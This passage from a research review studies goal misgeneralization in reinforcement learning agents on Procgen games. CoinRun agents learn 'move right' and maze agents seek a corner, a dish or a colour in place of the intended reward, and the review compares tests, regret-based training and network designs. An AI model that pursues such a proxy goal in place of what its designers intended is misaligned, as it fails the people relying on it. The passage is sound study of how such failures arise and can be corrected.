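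### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CoinRun. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end may be heading for the wall. To check, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If these episodes are representative, the chance that this agent would stop at the wall is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

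The wall was therefore not the actor's goal. The goal also could not be a fixed location in the level, because this agent has no memory and the camera follows it. The simplest remaining rule is "move right", but "keep going the way the character faces" would produce the same path. Distinguishing the two would require a mirrored level or a character that starts out facing left.

The critic had learned something different from the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent then went through the wall even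 though the critic's estimate fell.

An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. But the estimates affected the actor only during training, when moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall and the coin. Training never included the space behind the wall, so nothing corrected the actor for continuing to the right there.

### One encoder with two proxy goals

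The actor and the critic in these experiments shared their convolutional encoder and had separate layers only after it. In the simplest version of this design, the encoder turns an observation $o$ into features $z = \phi(o)$, and the two outputs are

$$\pi(a \mid o) \propto \exp(w_a \cdot z + b_a), \qquad V(o) = u \cdot z + c$$

Suppose one feature responds to the end wall. The critic can give this feature a large weight in $u$, while the actor gives it almost none. The actor's tendency to move right can come from a large constant $b_{\text{right}}$, which applies whatever the image shows, and its jumps can depend on other features. One encoder can therefore support two proxy goals, because a goal also depends on how later layers use the features.

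The two outputs also have different tasks. During training, a reward lost 0.1% of its value with each step of delay. For an agent that will certainly reach the coin, the 10-point reward is therefore worth about 8.2 points from 200 steps away and nearly 10 points from just beside the coin. The critic has to output different values in these two situations, and the end wall is a reliable sign that the coin is close, but the actor's best direction is the same in both.

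*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), supports the idea that the two tasks need different features. They compared shared and separate encoders in Procgen agents trained with PPO. With separate encoders, the actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. It also became much easier to tell whether two observations came from consecutive steps using the critic's features, and much harder using the actor's.

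Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared encoder generally cannot be optimal for both the actor and the critic. In their example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, the actor only needs to distinguish situations where it should accept the part from those where it should reject it. They measured information and performance rather than goals, so their results do not show whether separate encoders would make a CoinRun actor more likely to seek the coin.

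The actor and critic disagreed even though they had the same convolutions, padding and strides, and trained on the same levels. Those encoder features alone therefore cannot explain why one output learned a direction and the other learned a place beside a wall. The explanation must also include what each output had to compute.

### A corner and a dish

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of in what share of training levels the proxy and the intended goal must lead to different places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in two games set in 13-by-13 mazes. In "Cheese in the Corner", the proxy is the top left cell. In "Cheese on a Dish", it is a dish that normally lies under the cheese. Agents in both games used an IMPALA encoder without memory and trained for 200 million steps.

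| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in ordinary training levels | always in the top left cell | anywhere, on the dish |
| Cheese in distinguishing levels | anywhere | anywhere, usually away from the dish |
| Input channels that show the proxy | none | six, against one for the cheese |
| When the mouse reaches the proxy | the episode continues | the episode ends |
| Share of distinguishing levels needed | about 10% | about 1% |

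Below these shares, agents trained in the ordinary way got little reward on distinguishing levels but often reached the proxy, so incompetence alone doesn't explain their low reward. The tenfold difference suggests that a place proxy is harder to unlearn than an object proxy, but several other differences between the games could also explain it.

In ordinary levels of the corner game, the cheese is always in the same cell, so the mouse gets no practice finding it elsewhere. To learn the intended goal, it has to learn both what to seek and how to reach other parts of the maze. In the dish game, the mouse already knows how to reach an object anywhere and only has to learn which object to seek.

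The rules also penalize the two proxies differently. If the mouse touches the dish first, the episode ends and it loses the cheese. If it visits the corner first, it can still reach the cheese, and a detour of 30 steps reduces the reward by only about 3%. Distinguishing levels therefore give a stronger signal against the dish than against a detour through the corner.

The additional dish channels have the opposite effect. In ordinary levels, the cheese channel and all $D$ dish channels contain the same image $x$, so the response of a filter in the first layer is

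$$\left(w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\right) * x$$

Here $w_0$ is the filter's weights for the cheese channel, the $w_i$ are its weights for the dish channels, and $*$ is convolution. Because the channels are identical, each training update changes all these weights by the same amount. If they start near zero and each ends up close to $w$, then after the objects separate, the filter's response is $w$ to the cheese and $Dw$ to the dish. With six dish channels, the first layer responds six times as strongly to the dish as to the cheese. Real networks start from random weights and have many later layers, so the final preference need not have the same ratio.

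Abdel Sadek and colleagues added these channels to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. With only one dish channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, but adding channels made it significantly less robust. The network type was the same except for the number of input channels, so the tendency to pursue the dish depended strongly on how the input represented it.

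The thresholds of 10% and 1% depend on how long agents train. When 0.1% of levels in the dish game were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish if training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

A third game, "Keys and Chests", also counts against a simple ranking of place and object proxies. The mouse earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Keys are scarce in ordinary levels, so collecting as many as possible is a good proxy. Keys are objects, but the share of distinguishing levels needed was about 10%, as it was for the corner, even with twice as many training steps.

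### Regret-based training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues lowered these thresholds by changing how often the agent sees each level. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward the policy can expect:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary selects levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. When distinguishing levels are rare, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses little reward on average. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary that selects only distinguishing levels can raise the average loss to as much as 1, so the policy is no longer nearly optimal on the levels used for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of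 the minimum, its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level.

The adversary needs to look for levels with high regret rather than low reward. When it minimized reward instead, typically about 80% of the levels it collected in the corner game were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese. No policy can do better on such levels, so their regret is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

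In practice, the adversary keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also edits these levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method was robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The strongest method combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible reward and remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share, down to 0.001%.

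If no levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the adversary has none to select. In that case, the agent learned the intended goal only if edits could move the cheese away from the proxy or change the balance of keys and chests. Poor estimates of regret can also hurt performance. In Keys and Chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past results.

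Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of the improved agents on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels increased the number of positions at which the agent succeeded, but some agents still failed to seek the cheese at isolated positions. A single average score would not show these failures.

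### What a moved goal reveals about the network

A single moved goal can rule out only some of the possible rules, but many tests on the same agent can show whether its preferences form a consistent pattern. Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They then gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

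$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had trained with one rewarded object at a time, so training did not require their choices between unfamiliar pairs to be consistent. Similar tests could vary the positions of corners, walls and landmarks, which would describe place and direction goals in more detail than moving a single coin.

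However, more tests on the same agents would not reveal the effect of architecture. The main studies of moved goals used similar networks, and where the networks differed, other things did too.

| Study | Network | Input | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | IMPALA encoder, no memory | game image | PPO |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | larger residual encoder, with memory | game image | V-MPO |
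| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | based on IMPALA, no memory | grid with one or more channels per object type | PPO, with ordinary or regret-based level selection |

Agents with the same type of network learned different goals from different levels or inputs, so this kind of architecture does not determine the goal by itself. The studies do not show how strongly the architecture favours one goal over another when the training levels do not distinguish between them.

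Langosco and colleagues also trained the type of network they had used in Maze on their version of Keys and Chests, which they built from Heist. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the display of keys it already held. This type of network had learned to go to a corner in Maze even when the cheese was elsewhere, but in Keys and Chests it pursued an object even in a place where the object was useless.

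## Behavioural tests: changing the goal's colour or shape

An agent that seeks an object wherever it lies may still respond to only one of the object's features. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a version of Maze where the goal, a yellow diagonal line, was at a random spot in every training level. In the test levels, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They reported that the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the agent seemed to prefer colour.

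### Detecting the goal through one colour channel

Part of this result comes from how the game draws its images. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves each maze cell only 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the gem about 20% of the time and the line about half the time, so the agent often had no red line to choose.

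Researchers built a simpler version of the maze environment, with 5 by 5 cells, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained over 1,000 agents with the IMPALA encoder and ran more than 10 million test episodes. Agents crossed an invisible object on their way to a visible line about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

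The first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this split to the format of the input. The network receives red, green and blue as separate grids of numbers, called channels. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel, so a network can find a yellow line using either red or green. On a black background, an agent that used only one of these two channels would see the following:

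| Test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | both, and the line looks as it did in training | only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | only the gem | both, and the line looks as it did in training |
| Red line or green line | only the red line | only the green line |

So an agent that uses only green would seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it follows the same rule in both.

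To check the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

Single channels cannot be the whole explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it must have responded to shape as well. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line against a black background, where it is visible in only one channel. A yellow line looks exactly like a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Perhaps some agents had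 learned that the goal contains no green, since a network can also use a channel to rule objects out.

### The same network with different seeds

Within each experiment, the agents had the same architecture and training procedure, so neither can explain why some preferred the line and others the gem. The random seed set both the network's starting weights and the training levels, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

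Some preferences are rare enough that a normal study would miss them. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that is the true rate, a researcher who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds, which does not rule out rare exceptions.

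### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, which was red or black and had one of the four shapes. These 108 agents provided the preference data. For a model that predicts preferences from training, they added 190 agents whose training included unrewarded distractor objects, bringing the total to 298.

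The tests added green and two new shapes, so the 276 pairs came from 24 objects. The 89.73% accuracy of the scores described earlier excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. To measure how much an agent valued a feature, Brown and Young averaged its scores for all objects with that feature.

Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The preference for shape over colour is therefore an average over particular shapes and colours.

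Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When two successive goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

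### The saliency matrix

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, simulates how such preferences form. It describes each agent by ten numbers, $w$, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is

$$V(\phi) = \phi^\top S w$$

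The saliency matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. For a maze that contains only the goal $\phi_g$, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability $\Pi = 1/(1 + e^{-V(\phi_g)})$. Training then adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J = \Pi + \tau H(\Pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at $\Pi = 0.5$, and $\tau$ sets its weight. The entropy term keeps the probability from reaching 1. The gradient is

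$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau V(\phi_g))\,\Pi(1 - \Pi)\,S^\top \phi_g$$

It always points along $S^\top \phi_g$ and becomes zero when $V(\phi_g) = 1/\tau$. If $w$ starts at zero and training continues to that point, the value of any other object $\phi'$ is

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi'^\top SS^\top \phi_g}{\phi_g^\top SS^\top \phi_g}$$

The matrix $SS^\top$ thus measures similarity. The more similar an object is to the training goal, the more the agent values it.

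For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted entries needed to compare a blue cross with a red plus are as follows.

| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Plus | 0.587 | −1.025 |

An object's similarity to the red cross is the sum of the rows for its two features. This gives 7.866 for the blue cross, 3.664 for the red plus and 12.570 for the red cross itself. With the fitted $\tau = 0.698$, the values are

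$$V(\text{blue cross}) = \frac{7.866}{0.698 \times 12.570} \approx 0.90, \qquad V(\text{red plus}) = \frac{3.664}{0.698 \times 12.570} \approx 0.42$$

When the agent reaches one of the two objects, the model predicts that it is the blue cross 62% of the time, so shape matters more than colour. The same calculation for an agent trained on a red diamond gives 0.60 for a blue diamond and 1.04 for the red plus, so colour matters more. The main reason is that the diamond's own entry in $SS^\top$ is only 3.500, against 8.882 for the cross. These figures are approximate, because agents in the fitted model start with a slight tendency not to pursue objects.

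The model also reproduces the effects of training on a second goal. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60. Reaching $1/\tau \approx 1.43$ takes only 58% of the rise needed from zero, so the agent learns less about crosses. Earlier preferences persist because the second stage changes $w$ only along the direction for the new goal.

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to all 298 agents and measured error as the average divergence between predicted and observed choices. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.368 for one that gave every outcome the same probability. A version that ignored the order of the goals had an error of 0.153, so order explained little of the overall variation, although it mattered when two goals shared a feature. A model fitted only to one-goal agents also predicted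 the choices of two-goal agents far better than chance.

Brown and Young interpret $SS^\top$ as a measure of similarity under the network's architecture. But they fitted it to one architecture and one set of images, so it also reflects how the objects looked. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, has the lowest entry of any colour, 1.585.

### Whether convolution favours shape

Brown and Young attribute the shape preference to convolutional networks and cite two papers on image classifiers, neither of which isolates an effect of convolution. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 copies of a convolutional network on labelled photographs, then tested whether each matched new objects by shape or by colour. On one image set, the average share of shape matches rose from 45% early in training to 63% at the end. The final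 shares had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across seeds, although the networks were almost equally accurate. Ritter and colleagues attribute the preference partly to the labels and partly to the architecture.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) varied whether the names a small convolutional network learned were based on shape or colour. The network came to prefer whichever feature the names were based on, but it needed less training data to develop the colour preference.

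An agent trained by reward showed similar results. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught a convolutional agent to walk to the object that a word named. One word always referred to an object with a unique colour and shape, such as a black pencil. In the test, the agent chose between an object that matched only the shape and one that matched only the colour. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, it preferred colour. It developed a notable shape preference only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values.

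Experiments that varied the network also found a preference for colour when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. In *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), both convolutional networks tested showed this preference, and colour was easier than shape to read from their features even before training. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with ten seeds each. On images of simple coloured shapes, all three relied mainly on colour, though the convolutional network also used size and shape to some extent. Convolution was therefore not necessary for the colour preference and did not reverse it.

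How much a convolutional classifier relies on shape depends heavily on training, even when the architecture stays the same. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time to test the long-standing claim that these classifiers favour texture. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed out texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches to disrupt local shape. With a modern training method, the same architecture kept 62% after the shuffling.

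### Why the maze results differ

Both maze studies used convolutional networks that flatten their feature maps, but they differed in many other ways.

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Network | IMPALA encoder | three convolutional layers, with larger filters in the first two |
| Image | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Maze | 5 × 5 cells | 8 × 8 cells |
| Shape of training goals | line | cross, diamond, plus or ring |
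| Training steps | 10 million | 3 million per goal |
| Seeds | 100 or 512 per experiment | one per training sequence |

The colours alone could account for the disagreement. A yellow line on black is bright in both the red and green channels, while a red line is bright only in the red. Brown and Young's mazes have black walls, so the floor must be lighter. If the floor is white, then red, blue and black objects all appear dark in the green channel, as do the walls. A network that used this channel could not tell a red cross from a blue one, and it would need shape to tell either from a wall. It would therefore seem to prefer shape for the same reason that agents in the other mazes seemed to prefer colour.

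Seeds could also contribute. Brown and Young argue that their many training sequences partly compensate for using one seed for each. This helps with averages, but the 96 agents with two goals and no distractors are copies of only 12 original agents, so an accidental preference in one original could affect eight others. The contrast between the red cross and the red diamond comes from only two agents and might not recur with new seeds.

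### An experiment that could separate the causes

The training design of Scimeca and colleagues, in which colour and shape predict the answer equally well, could be adapted to mazes. Each agent would learn to reach one object, such as a red cross. Every level would also contain a distractor of another colour and shape, because an agent that always sees a single object could learn to approach any object. In the test, the agent would choose between an object with the goal's colour and one with its shape.

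Several networks would train on the same images and levels with the same method, for example the IMPALA encoder with flattening, the same encoder with pooling, Brown and Young's network and a vision transformer. Each would train with every combination of colour and shape, on both black and white floors. Varying the seeds for the starting weights and the levels separately would show which of the two changes the preference. An invisible-object test would measure accidental contacts, and only agents that still navigated well would count.

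The number of seeds depends on how much agents vary. Suppose that the share of shape choices has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds and that two networks differ by 0.15 on average. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.15^2} \approx 63$$

agents per network. Four networks with 64 agents each would need 256 training runs per floor colour. At the 40 GPU-minutes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed for each run, this would take about 170 GPU-hours.

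If the networks differed in the same way on both floors, the architecture would be responsible, whereas if they all moved from colour to shape when the floor changed, the image would be responsible. The architecture could also change the average preference while individual agents varied unpredictably with the seed. A saliency matrix for each network would show whether a difference applied to shapes in general or came from one unusual object, such as the cross.

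## Controlled comparisons: the same games with different networks

Several research groups have trained different networks on the same games, mostly to see which design scores best on new levels. These comparisons isolate the effect of architecture better than the moved-goal tests do, but they measure reward rather than the learned goal. Trumpp and colleagues ran the comparison that bears most directly on position. They replaced the flattening step of the IMPALA encoder with global average pooling and kept the games and the training method the same.

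### Pooling instead of flattening

The idea came from a programming mistake. Trumpp and colleagues were testing pruning, which removes a network's least important weights during training. Their code pruned only the fully connected layer after the flattening step, reducing it to a tiny fraction of its size, but the agent still performed well. They then noticed that standard image classifiers with a similar design average their feature maps at this point. They added this averaging to their encoder and named the result Impoola.

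The main experiments trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. In the easy setting, the agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and in the hard setting, on 1,000 levels for 100 million steps. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 means optimal play in every game. They also varied the width of both networks by multiplying the number of channels in each layer.

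The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest flattening network, with 35% fewer parameters. The two networks differ in width as well as pooling, since the largest Impoola had four times the standard number of channels and the largest flattening network had three times. The layer sizes imply that Impoola had about 1.59 million parameters in total and the flattening network about 2.45 million. But Impoola had 1.55 million parameters in its convolutional layers, compared with 0.87 million in the flattening network's, so part of the gain could come from its wider convolutions.

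Comparing networks of equal width is cleaner because their convolutional layers are identical. At twice the standard width, Impoola has 409,488 parameters and the flattening network has 1,441,680. In the easy setting, the flattening network did slightly worse than Impoola on the levels used for training and fell further behind on new ones. In the hard setting, Impoola did better on both. It also did better when agents trained on the generator's full range of levels, and when they used a version of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly.

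### Translation sensitivity maps

Trumpp and colleagues presented their BigFish results as translation sensitivity maps. They chose this game because its engine can draw the fish and the background separately. They collected scenes in which the player was near the centre of the screen, at least one other fish was present, and no fish was within 10 pixels of the border. They then shifted the fish by up to 8 pixels in each direction.

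Each point on the map represents one shift, and its brightness shows $S(v)$, the total change in the action probabilities. For example, if a shift moves 30% of the probability from "up" to "left", $S(v)$ is 0.6. The maximum is 2, when the policy switches entirely to different actions. The centre of the map is always zero because it represents the unshifted scene.

The flattening network's map was bright over much of its area, unlike Impoola's, even though a shift of 8 pixels moves the final features by only one cell. The maps do not cover larger shifts, such as from one corner of the screen to another.

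The sensitivity measure also counts some changes that make no difference to behaviour. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried every action in copied game states and found that the 15 actions in BigFish had only nine distinct effects. If a shift moves probability between two actions with the same effect, the measured sensitivity rises but the player's behaviour stays the same. This could exaggerate the difference between the networks. Maps from a single game also cannot show whether sensitivity explains the differences between games.

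### Fixed and moving cameras

Pooling helped most in games where the camera does not follow the agent. Trumpp and colleagues published the results for individual games as learning curves and discussed only the games where the camera follows the agent.

| Game | Camera | Flattening compared with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | follows the agent | ahead in the easy setting, especially early on, with signs of overfitting; behind at the end in the hard setting |
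| Ninja | follows the agent | ahead in the easy setting, especially early on; behind at the end in the hard setting |
| CaveFlyer | follows the agent | no advantage in the easy setting; behind at the end in the hard setting |
| Maze and Heist | shows a fixed map | in the group with the largest gains from pooling, with no separate figures |

Whether the camera follows the player could affect how much flattening and pooled networks differ. Suppose a channel responds to "food just right of the player", and the final feature map has 8 by 8 cells. With a fixed camera, the player and the food can be in 56 different pairs of neighbouring cells. A flattening network has a separate weight for each of these places, so it has to learn the same response 56 times, while a pooled network learns it once. With a camera that follows the player, the pair always appears in the same place, so the flattening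 network also learns the response only once.

Pooling also discards useful information when the camera follows the agent, because an object's position on the screen then gives its distance and direction from the agent. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that positional information helps early in training in such games but encourages overfitting later. CaveFlyer may be an exception because the player's ship turns freely, so the right action also depends on which way the ship faces.

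Other results from Keshari fit this pattern. He compared the flattening IMPALA encoder with a feature pyramid, which combines the feature maps from all three blocks and shrinks them to 4 by 4 cells before flattening. After 8 million training steps, the feature pyramid had the higher average score on new levels in seven of eight games. In BigFish, it scored 4.42 and the IMPALA encoder scored 1.22. The exception was CoinRun, where the feature pyramid scored 5.10 and the IMPALA encoder scored 6.35. CoinRun is the only one of the eight games in which the camera follows the agent in both directions.

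This is weak evidence about position because each network had only three seeds per game, several differences were small, and the feature pyramid also passes on finer detail from early layers. In StarPilot, its advantage on new levels disappeared in a second set of runs that trained for 25 million steps.

### Fewer weights or less position

Pooling also removes most of the weights in the layer after the encoder, which could improve training whether or not the policy becomes less sensitive to position. Sokar and Castro (2025) make a similar argument in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposing that large networks train well when the connection between the encoder and the fully connected layers, which they call the bottleneck, is small and well structured.

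Most of their experiments used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 20 Atari games with five seeds each. Widening the whole network lowered its score, and enlarging only the bottleneck to reach the same total size lowered it almost as much. They then removed 90% of the bottleneck's weights by several methods and left the other layers intact. Every method improved the wide network's score, even one that chose the connections to keep at the start and never changed them. Each remaining connection still had a separate weight for its cell, so these networks could use absolute position. Removing weights can therefore improve the score even without pooling.

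In Procgen, however, Trumpp and colleagues found that pruning the IMPALA encoder did not help PPO agents. They suspect that pruning works better for agents that learn action values, or that it needs longer training. Their variants of the pooling step also suggest that performance depends on more than the number of weights. The following figures, for networks of twice the standard width, are calculated from the layer sizes.

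| Final stage of the encoder | Numbers passed on | Parameters in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 4,096 | 1,048,832 |
| Average over each quarter of the map (2 by 2) | 256 | 65,792 |
| Largest value of the whole map | 64 | 16,640 |
| Average over the whole map | 64 | 16,640 |

Averaging over quarters achieves 95% of the reduction in parameters but keeps coarse information about position. In games with a fixed map, it did better than flattening but worse than averaging over the whole map. In games where the camera follows the agent, it matched flattening. The reduction in parameters is the same in all 16 games, so it cannot by itself explain why the benefit depends on the camera. But the games differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not change the camera within a game.

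Taking the largest value saves exactly as many parameters as taking the average. Trumpp and colleagues found that it reduced translation sensitivity less, and Sokar and Castro found that it scored lower on the 20 Atari games. Position could explain this difference, but so could training. If $h(u)$ is a channel's value at cell $u$ and there are $N$ cells, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h(u)} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u'} h(u')\right) = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial h(u)} \max_{u'} h(u') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(u) \text{ is the largest value} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

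With the average, every cell contributes to each training update, while with the maximum only one cell per channel does. Sokar and Castro suggest that the average keeps more information.

*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses max pooling, arguing that averaging blurs the most important features, on which estimates of future reward should depend. But its final max pooling keeps the feature maps at full size, and the encoder then flattens them and so still passes on absolute position. Its results therefore do not contradict the benefit of averaging over the whole map.

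Trumpp and colleagues found direct evidence that pooling changes training. They counted dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero. The share of dormant neurons in the encoder's second convolutional layer rose during training in the flattening network and fell in Impoola. They suggest that the huge layer after flattening disturbs the gradients that reach the early layers. Better gradients could help explain why Impoola was ahead even on the training levels in the hard setting, but Impoola could also have learned those levels faster because it learns each response once instead of 56 times.

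### Tokenized feature maps

Another way to avoid flattening is to treat each cell of the final feature maps as a token, which is a short list with one number per channel, and process every token with the same weights. Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, found this while studying soft mixtures of experts. These layers divide the tokens' information among several small networks, called experts, and had allowed large agents to improve. A single expert of the right size worked about as well as several, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from using tokens.

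In their simplest test, they took a standard agent, replaced flattening with tokens, and summed or averaged the results before the final layer. Let $h(u)$ now be the whole list of channel values at cell $u$, $A$ the shared weights, and $\sigma$ the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out constant terms, the averaged version and ordinary pooling compute

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \sigma\big(A\,h(u)\big) \quad \text{(tokens)}, \qquad z = \sigma\Big(A\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u h(u)\Big) \quad \text{(pooling)}$$

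Pooling and the token version both use the same weights in every cell, and neither result changes if the cells swap places. They differ in whether opposite values in two cells cancel out. If $A\,h(u)$ is 1 in one cell and −1 in another, pooling gives 0, while the token version gives 0.5 because the first cell still contributes. Tokens significantly improved the agent's scores in Atari, although the results depended on the architecture and on the choice between summing and averaging.

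Sokar and colleagues also compared ways of making tokens for a single expert. One token per cell worked best, and averaging small patches first came close. Tokens that each contained one channel's whole feature map did worse. The worst version shuffled all the encoder's output values in a fixed way before dividing them into tokens. Its tokens matched the best version's in number and size, so the number of weights could not explain its poor performance. After the shuffle, the shared weights no longer apply to the same features in every cell, so an agent cannot apply what it has learned in one place to another.

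These results suggest that sharing weights across positions has benefits beyond reducing the number of weights. They come mainly from standard Atari games, and the researchers did not measure translation sensitivity. The benefit also depended on the algorithm, since using a single expert did not significantly improve DQN.

A decisive experiment would vary access to position and network size separately. For example, adding coordinate channels to Impoola before its last convolutional block would restore access to position while adding very few weights. If pooling then no longer helped in games with fixed maps, its benefit probably came from removing position information. If pooling still helped, the network might not be using the coordinates, so the researchers would also have to measure its translation sensitivity.

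### Scores, random play and the choice of action

These comparisons depend on how the agent picks its actions during testing. It can sample from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action, which is called greedy selection. Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways and compared them with an agent that chose among all 15 actions at random. The figures are averages over six runs, three for each of his two encoders, on new levels after 8 million training steps.

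| Game | Random actions | Sampled from the policy | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but only half as much as random play when they chose greedily. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can keep repeating a failing sequence that random choices would eventually break. Combining the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not solve the problem. Greedy selection did better than sampling in FruitBot, so no single correction would make greedy and sampled scores comparable.

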